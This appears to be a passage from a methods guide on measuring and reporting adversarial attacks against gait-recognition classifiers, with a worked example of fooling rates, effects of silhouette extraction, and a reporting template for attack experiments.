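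Duan and colleagues ran a simpler test, in which they rounded every pixel to black or white. Silhouettes should contain only those two values, but about 2.8% of the pixels in their two datasets were grey. Most recognisers accept grey pixels, so an attack could hide small changes in them. Rounding reduced the mean impersonation rate from 52.5% to 47.5%, so most of the effect came from changes to the silhouette's shape. The test doesn't show whether those changes would survive extraction from a video.

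The extraction program also affects recognition without an attack. Fan and colleagues report GaitSet's accuracy on the original CASIA-B silhouettes and on a version with new ones:

| | Normal walk | Bag | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original silhouettes | 95.8% | 90.0% | 75.4% |
| New silhouettes | 92.3% | 86.1% | 73.4% |

Clean and attacked videos should go through the same silhouette extraction program. An experimenter who extracts silhouettes from the attacked videos but takes the clean accuracy from the dataset's original silhouettes could mistake a difference between extraction programs for an effect of the attack. The report should also name the program, because Sayera and colleagues compared four and found that the best one varied between datasets.

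They also altered only the probes and kept the gallery clean. This matches an attacker who controls their own recording but can't change the database.

Suppose the experimenter in the example turns the 80 successful recordings into videos, extracts the silhouettes again, and finds that the recogniser is still wrong on 56 of them. If it still identifies all 96 clean recordings after the same processing, the fooling rate from video is at least 56 / 96 = 58.3%. This attack stopped altering frames as soon as the silhouettes fooled the recogniser. An attacker who checked the answer after extraction could probably do better, by altering more frames in the other 24 recordings.

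### The finished table

The experimenter can now report the main experiment as follows:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Task | Identification without a threshold, gallery of 50 people |
| Test recordings | 100 from 50 people, 40 frames each, one camera angle |
| Clean error | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Attack | Untargeted, full knowledge of the recogniser |
| Change and cap | At most 10 silhouettes replaced, directly in the recogniser's input |
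| Fooling rate at the cap | 80 of 96 (83.3%) |
| Fooling rate at 1 and 3 frames | 29.2% and 62.5% |
| Fooling rate by clothing | Ordinary 75.5%, coat 91.5% |
| Median required count | 3 frames |
| Capped mean | 3.94 frames |
| Mean over successes | 2.73 frames, from 80 recordings |
| Average effort | 394 steps per recording |
| Adversarial accuracy | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The experimenter should also calculate a confidence interval for the fooling rate at the cap by resampling people rather than individual recordings, because each person contributed two.

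### A reporting form for any classifier

Readers can calculate some missing results from others. In the example, the attack corrected no clean errors, so an adversarial accuracy of 16% and a fooling rate of 83.3% give a clean accuracy of 0.16 / (1 − 0.833) = 96%. Readers need the cap to calculate the capped mean, because the same fooling rate and mean over successes give 3.94 with a cap of 10 and 5.60 with a cap of 20.

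The last column of the form shows which items readers can work out for themselves.

| Item | What to write | Can a reader reconstruct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Name, version, input processing, any defence | No |
| Test inputs | Source, number, selection, number of people or other groups | Rarely; exact percentages may reveal the number |
| Decision | Label, closest match or threshold; for a threshold, both clean error rates | No |
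| Goal | Untargeted or targeted, and how the attacker chose the targets | No |
| Access | What the attacker knows, sees and can alter | No |
| Success rule | Labels compared, and inputs in the denominator | Only if the counts fit a single rule |
| Clean error | Number wrong before the attack, out of all inputs | Yes, from adversarial accuracy and the fooling rate, if the attack corrected no errors |
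| Unit | What counts as one perturbation, and where the attacker makes it | No |
| Budget | Fixed or adaptive, with every limit or cap | No |
| Effort | Queries or steps, including restarts and failures | No |
| Fooling rate | Successes and attacked inputs, at a stated budget | Yes, from the required counts |
| Curve | Fooling rate at each budget up to the cap | Yes, from the required counts; no, from an average |
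| Median | Over all attacked inputs, with failures above the cap | Yes, from the curve |
| Capped mean | With each failure entered at the cap | Yes, from the curve, or from the fooling rate, mean over successes and cap |
| Adversarial accuracy | Number still right, out of all inputs | Yes, from clean error and the fooling rate, if the attack corrected no errors |
| Uncertainty | Interval, and whether it allows for groups and repeated runs | Partly; independent inputs need only the counts |
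| Baseline | Result of random changes with the same budget | No |
| Subgroups | Clean error and fooling rate for each relevant condition | Only from labelled results for every input |
| Individual results | Labels before and after, required count or "more than the cap", and group | No |
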